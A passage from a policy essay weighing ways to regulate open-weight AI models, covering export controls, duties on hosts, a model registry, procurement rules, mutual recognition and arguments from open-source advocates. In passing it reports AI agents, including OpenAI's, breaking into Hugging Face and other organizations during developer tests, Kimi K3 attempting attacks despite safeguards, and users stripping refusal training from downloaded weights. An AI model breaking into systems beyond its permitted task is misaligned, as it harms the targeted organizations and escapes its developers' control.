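A company can switch off a closed AI model after release. The June export-control order restricted only foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but the company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched them off for everyone, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No similar order could have recalled Kimi K3 after July 27, when Moonshot published its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.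 Anyone who had downloaded the file could keep it, copy it and run it on an unmonitored private machine. People who download a model's weights can also often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Even physical equipment is hard to remove once it has spread. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Congress set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese telecom equipment out of rural American networks and then had to find another $3 billion. The work is still unfinished after six years, even though officials could find out where the equipment was.

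An open-weight model is easiest to stop before its developer publishes it, and only the developer's own government can reliably do that. Beijing is considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Such restrictions could do more to keep dangerous Chinese models from spreading than any rule an American body could write, although China would adopt them for its own reasons.

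### Four ways to reach outsiders

**Duties on cloud hosts and resellers.** Thomas would bar cloud companies, resellers and businesses from offering a foreign model to Americans unless the body had certified the version they use. The administration has considered an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that Congress extend software liability law to the distribution of models, though it leaves open how much responsibility a site like Hugging Face should bear. Hosts are a point of control that Moonshot itself uses, since Kimi K3's license requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company.

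A rule on hosts would miss anyone who runs a model on private hardware or rents a server abroad. It would probably work best just after a release, because models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year or less, as Epoch AI found in 2025. Thomas replies that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That is plausible for accidents, but a criminal gang has good reason to avoid a host that checks its customers.

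**A registry of cleared open-weight models.** Under Thomas's plan, the supervising agency would test open-weight models at public expense and list those that pass. Anyone who wanted to deploy a rejected model could propose fixes and pay for a new test. Businesses could deploy only listed models and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not altered them to weaken safeguards or make them more dangerous.

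The registry would save thousands of businesses from testing the same model separately, but setting the pass mark would be difficult. Recent open models rarely refused requests in UK AISI's tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A strict test might therefore reject the best open models, while a lenient one would list models that help attackers. The declaration would also bind only people who sign it, and the registry would never check altered copies on private machines.

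**Procurement rules.** The government can refuse to buy from a company that ignores the body's standards, which Thomas suggests doing even before Congress acts. This would pressure a domestic developer that sells to federal agencies. According to Sharma, every limit Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, and a ban on downloads might not be lawful. In December 2025, for example, Congress ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days. Procurement rules do not reach private customers, and the government does not always control its own use of models. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model.

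In November the administration was also discussing whether to require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A disclosure rule would let the public see which businesses depend on those models, but it would not make the models safer.

**Mutual recognition.** Google wants other countries to accept models that its proposed regulator has verified, and Thomas expects each country eventually to test its own companies' models and recognize the others' approvals. A developer would face one set of tests instead of dozens. This could work well between the United States and allies such as Britain, whose institute already tests models with CAISI. It would miss developers in countries that don't take part, and the leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese. To cover their models, Washington would have to trust the Chinese government's tests or retest the models itself.

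| Remedy | Outsider it reaches best | Uses it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosts and resellers | Foreign developers selling through American companies | Private hardware and foreign servers |
| Registry | Businesses that deploy open-weight models | Secretly altered copies and users who never register |
| Procurement rules | Domestic developers that want federal contracts | Private business and personal use |
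| Mutual recognition | Closed-model developers in allied countries | Countries outside the agreement |

All four miss a hostile user who already has the weights and a private computer.

### The objection from open-source advocates

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Some signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model. But the case for openness doesn't depend on that interest, and UK AISI, which worries about misuse, also lists the benefits. A business can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights.

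Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos where fixes reach users slowly. But Hugging Face's experience suggests that removing open models would also hurt some defenders.

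Advocates of open models also see such rules as exclusionary. The companies that sell closed models would help run a body that decides whether businesses may use cheaper alternatives, and the makers of those alternatives would have no vote. Thomas partly avoids this by putting the supervising agency, rather than the members, in charge of the open-weight rules. The agency would still draw on the members' expertise, and an American startup that builds on open models would have less say than Google.

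Excluding open models could also make customers trust American AI less. After the June order against Anthropic, the defense contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate", according to an essay in Lawfare. A Japanese lab advertised its model as free of export-control risk.

The administration's voluntary reviews of advanced models have so far exempted open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, adds that open models may face review later if their abilities jump. The exemption is a reasonable way to protect a weaker competitor, but it gives the least scrutiny to the releases that nobody can reverse. If the reviews became compulsory and the exemption stayed, a developer could avoid review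 by publishing its weights.

### The case for binding the leaders anyway

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 training operations, which would put it below the computing threshold, but a rule for large developers would cover OpenAI regardless of how much computing a given model took to train.

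The newest dangerous abilities have also appeared at these companies first. The most capable models in UK AISI's tests have always been closed. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out, significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Rules for a few leading companies would therefore apply to each new ability during the months when nobody else has it and defenders know least about it.

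Firms outside a safety body weaken its rules mainly where the danger is misuse by customers. In the 2026 incidents, however, the models that broke into other organizations were running in their developers' own tests. A body that bound only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI could inspect those test systems and require the companies to keep them off the internet, and nothing Moonshot or Z.ai published would undo that protection.
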